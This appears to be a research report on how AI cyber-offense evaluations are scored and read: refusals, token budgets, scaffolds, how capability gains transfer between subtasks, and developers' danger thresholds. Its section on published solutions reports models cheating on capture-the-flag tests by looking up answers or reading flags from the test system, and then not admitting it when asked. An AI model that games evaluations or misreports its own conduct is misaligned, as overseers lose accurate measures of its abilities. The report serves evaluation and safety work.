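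If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose that earlier results from many AI models put the difficulty of the finding tasks at −2 and that of the exploit and evasion tasks at 0. An older model has ability 0, and a newer one has ability 1:

| | Finding | Exploit writing | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Newer model, predicted | 95% | 73% | 73% |
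| Newer model, observed | 95% | 73% | 50% |

The finding score rose by 7 points and the exploit-writing score by 23, but a single improvement in ability explains both gains. It doesn't explain the evasion score, which is 23 points below the prediction, so only evasion looks like a separate skill.

In the Rasch model, one extra unit of ability multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 2.7 on every task. So comparing these ratios is usually fairer than subtracting percentages, though it is exact only if all the tasks in a test are equally hard.

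Even this method can show only that a model is worse at evasion than its other scores would predict, not that it is worse at evasion than at finding flaws in absolute terms. It infers difficulty from the AI models' own results, so if all of them were bad at evasion, it would rate the evasion tasks as hard. Comparing the two skills directly requires an outside measure of difficulty, such as the time a human needs for each task.

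*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) combined the method with human times. It put Cybench tasks on the same scale as software and machine-learning tasks, and 92.3% of its predicted human times for Cybench were within a factor of two of the actual times. It left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because their difficulty estimates are unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to their 250 defensive tasks and found that their 11 agents fell into three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on a task of median difficulty.

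Both studies estimate a single ability for each AI model, so they can't show whether its skills are uneven. Showing that would require estimating a separate ability for each subtask and checking that the extra abilities predict the results better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for safety behaviour, analysing 192 models on eight benchmarks and finding that three factors explained most of the differences between models. No one seems to have published this kind of analysis for the separate parts of a cyberattack.

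### Budgets and scaffolds

A small token budget can make a model look worse at network attacks than at short puzzles, because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a human expert needs. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend in time horizons over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

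AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. If so, they may help less with evasion, because an attacker often can't tell whether an action has raised an alarm. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

A spending cap can also distort a comparison between two kinds of work. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026) tested models on Cybench and on BOTS v1, which tests defensive skills with questions about recorded break-ins. They then rescored the finished runs as if each had stopped at $0.80 instead of $2.10. With the higher cap, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% instead of 55.6% on Cybench, but only 93.9% instead of 91.3% on BOTS, so the gap between its defensive and offensive scores was 20 points instead of 36. GPT-5.5 gained less than three points on Cybench, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained ten. The order of the three models didn't change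 on either test.

A model that runs out of tokens wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with more. In the joint government exercise, Model E hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit barely raised its score because it kept repeating plans that hadn't worked. The best evidence of whether a limit held a score down is a curve of success rate against tokens allowed. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens.

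Time limits raise the same problem and also penalise slow models. In the two-hour *ExploitGym* runs, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%.

Scaffolds can affect scores more than the choice of model does. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 in five agent designs on 20 small targets. The success rate for finding and confirming the flaw ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% across the designs. Averaged over all designs, the three models' success rates were within about five points of each other.

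The best design ran three agents separately and kept the strongest result, so part of its advantage probably came from having three attempts. It beat a single agent by 20 points when the source code was hidden, but by only 7 when the agents could read it. The choice of design therefore changed both the overall score and the apparent gap between searching with and without the source code.

### Refusals and safety filters

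A refusal usually counts as a failure. Models tend to refuse exploit writing more often than code review or defensive work, so refusals can look like uneven skill. Kassianik and colleagues found an extreme case in Claude Fable 5, which scored 88.4% on BOTS but 0% on Cybench, where it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools.

They also tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on Cybench before and after OpenAI verified their account for security work.

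| Model | Solved before | Refused before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 87.2% |

The order of the three models reversed. Before verification, Sol had solved all 11 attempts it didn't refuse, and Terra had solved 77 of 78, so their low scores were almost no evidence of their skill. Verification may not explain the whole change, because the runs took place at different times and all three models' BOTS scores fell by 12 to 14 points.

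A developer can also try to limit the skill itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers removed exploit collections and malware source code from its training data and trained it to refuse some cyber requests. Either measure could explain a low exploit score for such a model. Refusal counts for each subtask, ideally from runs with the filters off, would help separate the two effects.

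### Published solutions and unintended routes

Public CTF tasks and old vulnerabilities often have published solutions, which a model may remember from training or look up during the test. New flaws and private ranges usually lack published solutions, so a model can seem better at the subtasks that have been public longest.

Kassianik and colleagues tested memory by asking models the BOTS questions without tools or data. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points, while GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18.4%. The two had scored within a point of each other with tools, so similar totals may hide very different amounts of recall. The rebuilt ExploitBench was a less direct test of recall in exploit writing.

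Looking up answers can distort scores even more. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models web access and one attempt at each of 23 Cybench tasks. They then checked the transcripts for searches for solutions and attempts to read flags from the test system. With no rule against it, 37.1% of successes involved cheating. They repeated the test with an instruction not to cheat:

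| Model | Tasks passed, no rule | Passed without cheating, no rule | Passed without cheating, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed the same number of tasks, but GPT-5.5 had almost twice as many clean passes. That gap doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was much less skilled, because it passed 20 tasks without cheating with the rule in place. Subtracting cheated passes removes undeserved credit, but it also counts tasks the model could have solved honestly as failures. Rerunning the test with the shortcut closed is the better remedy.

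The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a 14.1% cheating rate for GPT-5.4 on AISI's own cyber tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute reviews transcripts by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results. Asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for this review, since they didn't reliably admit to it.

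An unintended route can involve real hacking too, as when models in *ExploitGym* reached the flag through a different flaw from the intended one. If a test reports only flags, readers could mistake improvement at finding flaws for improvement at writing exploits.

### Few tasks and few attempts

The Beam report describes 40 challenges that test single skills and 10 that test long attacks. If a model scored about 50% on both sets, and either always or never solved any given task, the standard errors would be about 8 and 16 points. The two scores would have to differ by about 35 points before the chance selection of tasks became an unlikely explanation. Repeating the same ten tasks wouldn't help, since the model would get the same result every time.

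More attempts help when results vary. In the joint government exercise, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little between five and ten.

The number of attempts can also change which model ranks higher. In the tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But DeepSeek solved slightly more tasks at least once in four attempts, 73.6% compared with 72.8%. DeepSeek solved 92 tasks in some attempts but not others, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra, so it had more to gain from retries.

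When each model attempts a task only once, its consistency is hard to separate from its skill. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview alone exploited 56 flaws and GPT-5.5 alone exploited 26, which it takes as a sign of different strategies. Some of that difference could be luck, because two identical models with a 50% chance of solving a task would get different results half the time.

### Checklist for comparing two scores

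1. Check that both scores are average success rates, or that both are shares of tasks solved at least once, with the same number of attempts.
2. If one test is a long chain, look for step counts as well as finished runs.
3. Treat a score near 0% or 100% as a limit of the test. Elsewhere, compare successes per failure as well as percentages.
4. Look for differences in scaffold, tools, tokens and time, and check whether success was still rising when the runs stopped.
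5. Count refusals separately for each subtask.
6. Find out whether solutions were public, whether the model had web access, and whether anyone read the transcripts.
7. Check whether a flag proves the intended skill or any route to the goal.
8. Count the tasks before the attempts. With ten tasks, one task is worth ten points.
9. Compare the gap with those of other models on the same two tests. If every model shows a similar gap, the tests may simply differ in difficulty.

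## Whether a gain in one subtask predicts gains in the others

Suppose a developer measures a large jump in a model's exploit writing and has no time to test other subtasks before release. The reason for the improvement determines whether the developer should also expect the model to be better at moving through networks.

### Shared ability or separate skills

One hypothesis is that a shared ability lifts every subtask. A new model reasons better, writes better code or works longer without help, and all of this is useful at every stage of an attack. The rival hypothesis is that the subtasks rely on separate skills, which improve when a developer trains for them or adds the right tools. They make different predictions:

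| Situation | If a shared ability dominates | If separate skills dominate |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is much better at exploits | Its gains elsewhere are unusually large too | Its gains elsewhere are nothing special |
| Several models come out at about the same time | They rank similarly on every subtask | The ranking changes with the subtask |
| A developer trains a model on one subtask | The others improve as well | Mostly that subtask improves |
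| A developer is behind its competitors | It is about equally far behind on every subtask | It is further behind on some than on others |

Both can be partly true. The gain on subtask $k$ from one model to the next is roughly

$$\Delta_k = \lambda_k G + u_k$$

where $G$ is the improvement in shared ability, $\lambda_k$ is how much the subtask depends on it, and $u_k$ is improvement specific to that subtask. Unequal gains are therefore no argument against a shared ability, because $\lambda_k$ can differ. A subtask that doesn't move at all while several others leap is much harder to reconcile with one.

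### Why levels are weak evidence

Newer models score higher on nearly everything, so almost any two scores rise together over time. Here are invented results for six successive models:

| Model | Exploit writing | Gain | Evasion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | | 10% | |
| B | 30% | +10 | 25% | +15 |
| C | 45% | +15 | 30% | +5 |
| D | 50% | +5 | 45% | +15 |
| E | 65% | +15 | 50% | +5 |
| F | 70% | +5 | 65% | +15 |

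The models rank in the same order on both subtasks, so the rank correlation of the levels is 1, but the correlation of the gains is about −0.9. Evasion improved only a little whenever exploit writing improved a lot, so using a jump in exploit writing to predict a jump in evasion would have been wrong every time.

Changes between successive models are the better test, provided that we compare their sizes. Nearly all of these changes are positive, so improvement in two subtasks at once is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Stronger evidence would be larger-than-usual gains in one subtask coming with larger-than-usual gains in another.

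The drawback is noise. Suppose two subtasks really do move in perfect step, but each score has a random error of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured levels will correlate at

$$\frac{25^2}{25^2+5^2} \approx 0.96$$

A gain contains the errors of two scores. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured gains will correlate at only

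$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+2\times 5^2} \approx 0.67$$

The measured correlation between gains can be moderate even when the true correlation is perfect. Estimating the true correlation takes far more than a handful of models, but cyber tests rarely cover more than that under the same conditions.

### Four models on two AISI tests

AISI's results from spring 2026 cover too few models for us to learn much from them. Four models have scores on its expert CTF tasks, which we can compare with complete runs of The Last Ones.

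| Model | Expert CTF tasks | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | Assumed 0 |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.74. If the tests were unrelated, agreement at least this close would still occur one time in six.

The inputs are also uncertain. GPT-5.4's zero is well supported, because AISI ran it ten times before any model had finished the range. The zero for Opus 4.7 is a guess, though a reasonable one, since GPT-5.5 was reportedly only the second model to finish. Using the older version of Mythos Preview, which completed 3 runs and so ties with GPT-5.5, raises the correlation to 0.89. Keeping the newer version's 6 runs but using the 73% CTF score that AISI first reported for Mythos Preview gives 0.95. The original correlation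 and these two alternatives are all defensible, but they all compare levels of performance rather than gains.

Two OpenAI models each improved on their predecessor in both expert CTF tasks and the range. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the CTF score rose by 19 points and complete runs of the range went from 0 to 3. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's later comparison, the CTF score rose by 10 points and complete runs went from 2 to 7. In percentage points, the larger CTF gain came with the smaller gain on the range. But in successes per failure, which allows for the ceiling on scores, the CTF gains were 2.3-fold and 3.4-fold, so the larger one came with the larger gain on the range. Because the result depends on the scale, these two comparisons can't establish whether larger CTF gains predict larger gains on the range.

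### What a general factor in benchmarks can show

Researchers have much more data on general benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. The analysis covered 96 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting) with scores on all of twelve benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents and professional work. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

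Release date alone explained about half the differences between models on the leading factor, so that result is weaker evidence for a shared ability than it looks. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, so the size of release date's effect is very uncertain. The drop was 24 points when Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting.

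Removing the date trend also removes real progress, since newer models are better. The remaining variation is closer to a comparison of models from the same period, and one factor still dominates it. So general improvement over time doesn't fully explain the agreement between benchmarks.

Zhu also predicted scores on each professional-work benchmark from scores on the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. A model's general level therefore explains most of how it compares with other models on a new test, and its particular strengths add a little. With some prediction methods, the three factors did no better than the average.

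Other studies find much the same. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), a single factor explains almost 70% of the variance, and the analysis supports up to three factors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single rating that predicts most scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. A developer's training choices can apparently shape the strengths and weaknesses of several generations of its models. A difference in scores between an OpenAI model and a Claude model could therefore reflect these developer-specific strengths and weaknesses as well as general ability.

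The nearest equivalent with a cyber test is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They asked whether a measure of general ability can forecast a particular skill. On 38 models and six general benchmarks, they compared four predictors, with errors on a scale where 1 means 100 percentage points:

| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
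| Leading component of the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Rating from people's votes in Chatbot Arena | 0.080 |
| Computing power used in training | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

A model's general ability predicted its score on a held-out benchmark about twice as accurately as its release date did. This is better evidence for a shared ability than a correlation between score levels, because release date would have predicted the score just as well if there were only a time trend.

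Pimpale and colleagues then tested 17 models on Cybench and forecast scores for January 2026. They predicted future Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, and Cybench scores from those ratings. The forecast was 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available one. In tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 65% of its Cybench tasks without cheating. That is close to the higher forecast, but the model had web access and attempted only part of Cybench. The forecast also covers a mixed set of puzzles, so even if it were exactly right, it wouldn't show that general ability predicts evasion or lateral movement.

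Within cyber offense, *AgentCyberRange* offers one comparison of systems from roughly the same time, as all six were current in spring 2026. The rank correlation between their performance at breaking into websites and at spreading through networks is 0.99, which fits well with a shared ability. But some of the agreement comes from the study's design, because each system used the same or a similar scaffold on both sets of tasks, and the network tasks began with a break-in.

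### Cyber and software time horizons

If a shared ability drives progress, related fields should improve at similar rates. AISI compared its time horizons for cyber tasks with those for software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, and found them close. AISI calculated the software figure from METR's data, using the same 80% reliability and about the same period. The table also includes METR's own estimates and one from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals to measure how long tasks take humans.

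| Estimate | Tasks | Reliability | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

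The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and METR's figures come from METR (2026).

AISI's two figures, 4.7 and 4.2 months, are practically the same. Leaving out a single model can shift the cyber estimate by about as much as the difference between them. However, METR's two estimates differ far more than AISI's cyber and software figures do, so the close agreement may partly depend on the choice of period.

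Token limits also affect the estimated doubling time. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months comes from attempts with a small token budget, and the recent trend was about 60% steeper with a larger one. If the same correction applied to the whole period, the cyber horizon would double about every 2.9 months.

The two sets of tasks also overlap. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its "software" suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Some of the agreement may arise because both sets include cyber tasks.

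Two fields whose time horizons double at the same rate could still be improving at different speeds, because equal growth in minutes needn't mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall in the flat range if cyber tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown.

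Similar doubling times show that the overall trends in software and cyber are alike, but not that the models with unusually large gains in software also had unusually large gains in cyber. The trends do suggest a common cause. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and AISI's estimate of the cyber doubling time also got shorter once it covered only that period. METR reports similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different absolute levels.

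### Specialised training as a partial experiment

The clearest test would be to train a copy of a model on a single subtask and measure its performance on all the others. No developer has published exactly this test. OpenAI's security models come closest, because each one starts from a general model with known scores, and each pair was released close enough together that the time between them hardly affects the comparison.

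#### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives three comparisons between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain in points | Increase in successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering described flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 1.3-fold |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 1.4-fold |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 | 1.9-fold |

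All three rose, and exploit writing rose most on either measure. Its gain in points was more than three times the gain on CyberGym, but much of that difference is because CyberGym scores had little room left to rise.

The CyberGym gain may not reflect improvement in the intended skill. It amounts to about 57 tasks if OpenAI ran the full set, and Ding and Wu found far more tasks than that to be inconsistent. SEC-Bench Pro provides better evidence that skill at finding flaws improved along with skill at exploiting them.

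These gains may not come from one skill improving another. OpenAI set out to improve the whole sequence from finding a flaw to repairing it, so the model may have been trained directly on each part. OpenAI also made the model more permissive. If GPT-5.5 refused more exploit tasks than auditing tasks, fewer refusals would raise the exploit score most, even with no change in skill.

#### GPT-5.6-Cyber

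The next model makes a simple story harder to maintain. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it started from:

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench, 300 turns | GPT-5.6 Sol |
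| ExploitBench, 600 turns | The gap narrows |

Sol's higher score on Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing is weak evidence that training for exploits made GPT-5.6-Cyber worse at finding flaws. A model gets points for severe, usable findings, a working proof of concept and a good written report, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. If that is right, the gap comes from the writing. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on the other discovery test, which gives the model the current version of a real program and asks for the most harmful flaws it can find. That test also grades the write-up, so neither result measures discovery alone.

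The two exploit tests also give different results. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length and use more tokens, so a limit on turns might lower its score more than Sol's. The gap narrows at 600 turns, which fits this explanation. ExploitBench also leaves more of the target's protections on and gives less information about the flaw, so the two tests may measure partly different skills. If specialised training can raise one exploit score and not the other, we shouldn't expect a single exploit benchmark to predict much about evasion.

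GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead over Sol on ExploitGym was probably small. Later figures for the updated version of the test were 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 30.3% for Sol, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber had led its own starting model by 13.6 points. Refusals also fell much further than they had with GPT-5.5-Cyber. On OpenAI's test of risky requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing logins, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol 2.0%, even with the filters around Sol removed. Yet Sol scored higher on ExploitBench, so the model that refused far less did not do better on every exploit test.

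OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some specialised tasks it was directly trained on, but not enough to reach the "Critical" level. That wording is slightly more consistent with gains in separate skills than with a general improvement.

The older *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds little evidence. It describes a version of OpenAI's open-weight model that OpenAI fine-tuned for hacking. This version performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 overall, but OpenAI left out its score on college-level CTF tasks because those tasks were in its training data. In general, specialised training is most likely to spoil the test for the subtask it covers most.

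None of OpenAI's comparisons for GPT-5.5-Cyber or GPT-5.6-Cyber covers lateral movement, persistence or evasion. They can show whether finding and exploiting flaws improve together, but not whether the skills used after a break-in improve too.

### How far open-weight models trail on each kind of test

Another way to test for a shared ability is to ask how many months a developer is behind. If one ability drives everything, a model that matches the leaders of four months ago on short tasks should match them on long attacks too. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag of two open-weight models on both:

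| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both models have a longer lag on the network attack. AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, but treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for the leading open-weight models of 2025.

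Measuring lag in months is also coarse. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out three months apart, so a model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 can be rated three months further behind. GLM-5.2, however, fell well short of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. It averaged 11 steps, according to TechInformed, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, changed the picture within weeks. It averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6, a model five months older. The leading US models averaged 28.5. In exploit development, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent leading models. (CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre.)

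The testers disagree somewhat about what Kimi K3 lacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved some of the long CyScenarioBench attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% at the end of 2025. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less in basic security knowledge than in reliability and efficiency over a long operation. The Decoder links the weak exploit results to allegations of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation might pass on common skills better than rare ones, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary shortage of exploit training.

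Irregular's explanation suggests a third possibility, that most of the scores depend on two general abilities rather than on one shared ability or many separate skills. The ability to stay on track through long tasks isn't specific to hacking, and it may improve at a different pace from reasoning or coding. If so, gains would predict other gains among short tasks and among long attacks, but gains on short tasks wouldn't reliably predict gains on long attacks, or the reverse.

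### The evidence for each pair of subtasks

Finding and exploiting flaws is the only pair with several usable gains. The table shows how much successes per failure increased in three comparisons:

| Comparison | Finding or triggering flaws | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 2.4-fold (CyberGym) | 11-fold (ExploitGym, ordinary programs) |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber | 1.4-fold (SEC-Bench Pro) | 1.9-fold (ExploitGym) |
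| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 1.5-fold (SEC-Bench Pro) | 1.7-fold (ExploitGym) |

Finding flaws and exploiting them both improved in every comparison, and the largest gain in one came with the largest gain in the other. A large gain in finding flaws is therefore a reason to expect better exploits, but how much better varies. The exploit gain was more than four times the finding gain in the Claude comparison, and the two were nearly equal in the last comparison. EVMbench is the main contrary evidence. Its rank correlation between detecting and exploiting flaws in smart contracts is about −0.2, but that correlation compares skill levels rather than gains, and the exploit scores are very noisy.

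The other pairs have less behind them:

| Pair | Evidence on gains | Have they moved together? |
|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles and whole-network attacks | Both rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but open-weight models trail by longer on networks | Loosely |
| Exploit writing and whole-network attacks | Both rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Yes, in one comparison |
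| Reverse engineering and exploit writing | Both rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Yes, in one comparison |
| Evasion and long attacks or real products | Evasion stayed flat while GPT-6 Astra's other scores more than doubled | No |
| Reconnaissance and lateral movement | No separate scores for successive models | No data |
| Persistence and any other subtask | No scores for successive models | No data |

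The pairs of subtasks that improved together from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra aren't independent evidence, because they all come from comparing the same two models. An unusually large general improvement would produce all of them, and so would heavy training on several skills at once.

Evasion is the clearest exception. If evasion had improved even as modestly as finding flaws did on SEC-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 61% instead of 52%. The test could have missed a small gain, but probably not one of that size. One possible reason is that evasion is hard to check, since Epoch AI warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have shared in the recent acceleration. But the flat result comes from one tester, one developer's models and a small set of tasks, so it might not hold for other kinds of evasion.

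Gains in reconnaissance and persistence have not yet been measured because *AgentCyberRange* and *CyberPersistBench* are both new. Testing two successive models in the same scaffold on either benchmark would provide a first measurement.

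## What uneven skills mean for danger thresholds and early warning

Some AI developers set danger thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger precautions. To apply a threshold, a developer has to decide from a set of uneven scores whether a model has reached it. A model that scores 100% on exploit writing and 52% on evasion could be above or below the threshold, depending on how the developer combines the two scores.

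### How three developers define the threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the top level:

- It can find unknown flaws and write working zero-day exploits, of every severity, for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

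A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it meets either condition. If the two abilities always appeared together, OpenAI would need only one condition. Having two covers a model that writes excellent exploits but can't navigate a network, as well as one that runs inventive attacks but can't break into many different products.

If the rule had required both abilities, GPT-6 Astra might have stayed below Critical until December 2026. When OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, the evidence it published was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. Strong public evidence for the second condition came three months later, when Astra solved Zero Energy. According to Thesis9, AISI says this result supports the Critical rating, particularly on the second condition.

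The rule also makes it harder to clear a model than to flag it, because one strong result on either condition puts a model at Critical, while ruling Critical out takes evidence on both. OpenAI leaves the testing of network attacks to outside evaluators, which made little difference for Astra but would matter for a model just below the Critical threshold.

Neither condition mentions evasion or persistence, so Astra's evasion score didn't count against it. The word "many" is also debatable, since OpenAI's expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system.

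| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | Critical | A Critical Capability Level | None |
| Who does the attacking | The model, without human help | A person or group, with the model's help | Not applicable |
| Earlier warning level | High | An alert threshold | Not applicable |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model needs to follow one of the main paths to severe harm. A model therefore reaches a level once it has every ability needed for any one path. OpenAI's rule has the same structure. But DeepMind describes the cyber risk as a model assisting with an attack, while both of OpenAI's conditions describe a model working alone. In April 2026 DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, but not for cyber.

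Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks. The policy says Anthropic also considers risks other than catastrophic ones important, and the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. But because the policy has no cyber threshold, readers can't check such a decision against one published beforehand.

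### The argument for early warning

Uneven skills may make danger easier to see coming. The argument has four steps:

1. A serious attack needs several abilities.
2. Those abilities mature at different times.
3. Evaluators can test them separately.
4. Some abilities will therefore reach a dangerous level before a model can carry out the whole attack, which gives people time to prepare.

Google DeepMind uses a similar idea in its early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, low enough to catch a model that might cross the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap has to be at least as large as the improvement expected between assessments. If a score can rise by 5 points a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert threshold has to be at least 20 points below the critical level. If progress is too fast for this buffer, DeepMind may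 test more often or move the threshold.

A safety buffer doesn't work if scores on the test used to measure it jump suddenly past it. Early warning then depends on another score changing first and on someone recognising that change as a warning. Two jumps in 2026 show how well this worked.

### Exploit writing from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could rarely write a working exploit. Mythos Preview, released in April, wrote about ten times as many in ExploitGym.

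CyberGym scores did not indicate this, because they rose by 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by another 16 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Partial progress on exploits was a better warning sign. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to build primitives inside V8's sandbox, but it couldn't escape it. An evaluator who had measured this in February would have had about two months' notice. But ExploitBench, which scores these intermediate steps, appeared only that spring, so much of the warning is visible only in hindsight. Evaluators also can't tell from a partial result how long the next step will take, and models could have stayed stuck inside the sandbox for a year.

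The best exploit score on EVMbench, a smart contract benchmark, had also risen from under 20% to 72% by February. This suggested that AI was quickly getting better at writing smart contract exploits, but it was weak evidence that browser exploits would improve next, because smart contracts lack most of the defences that make browsers hard to exploit.

### Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

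In the second case, how much notice there was depends on what counts as the warning. The table measures notice against GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, the date given in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

| Sign | Date in 2026 | Notice before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases its first model treated as High for cyber | February | Six to seven months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol gets the best result on The Last Ones | July | One to two months |
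| OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra | 7 August | 27 days |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 1 September | 2 days |
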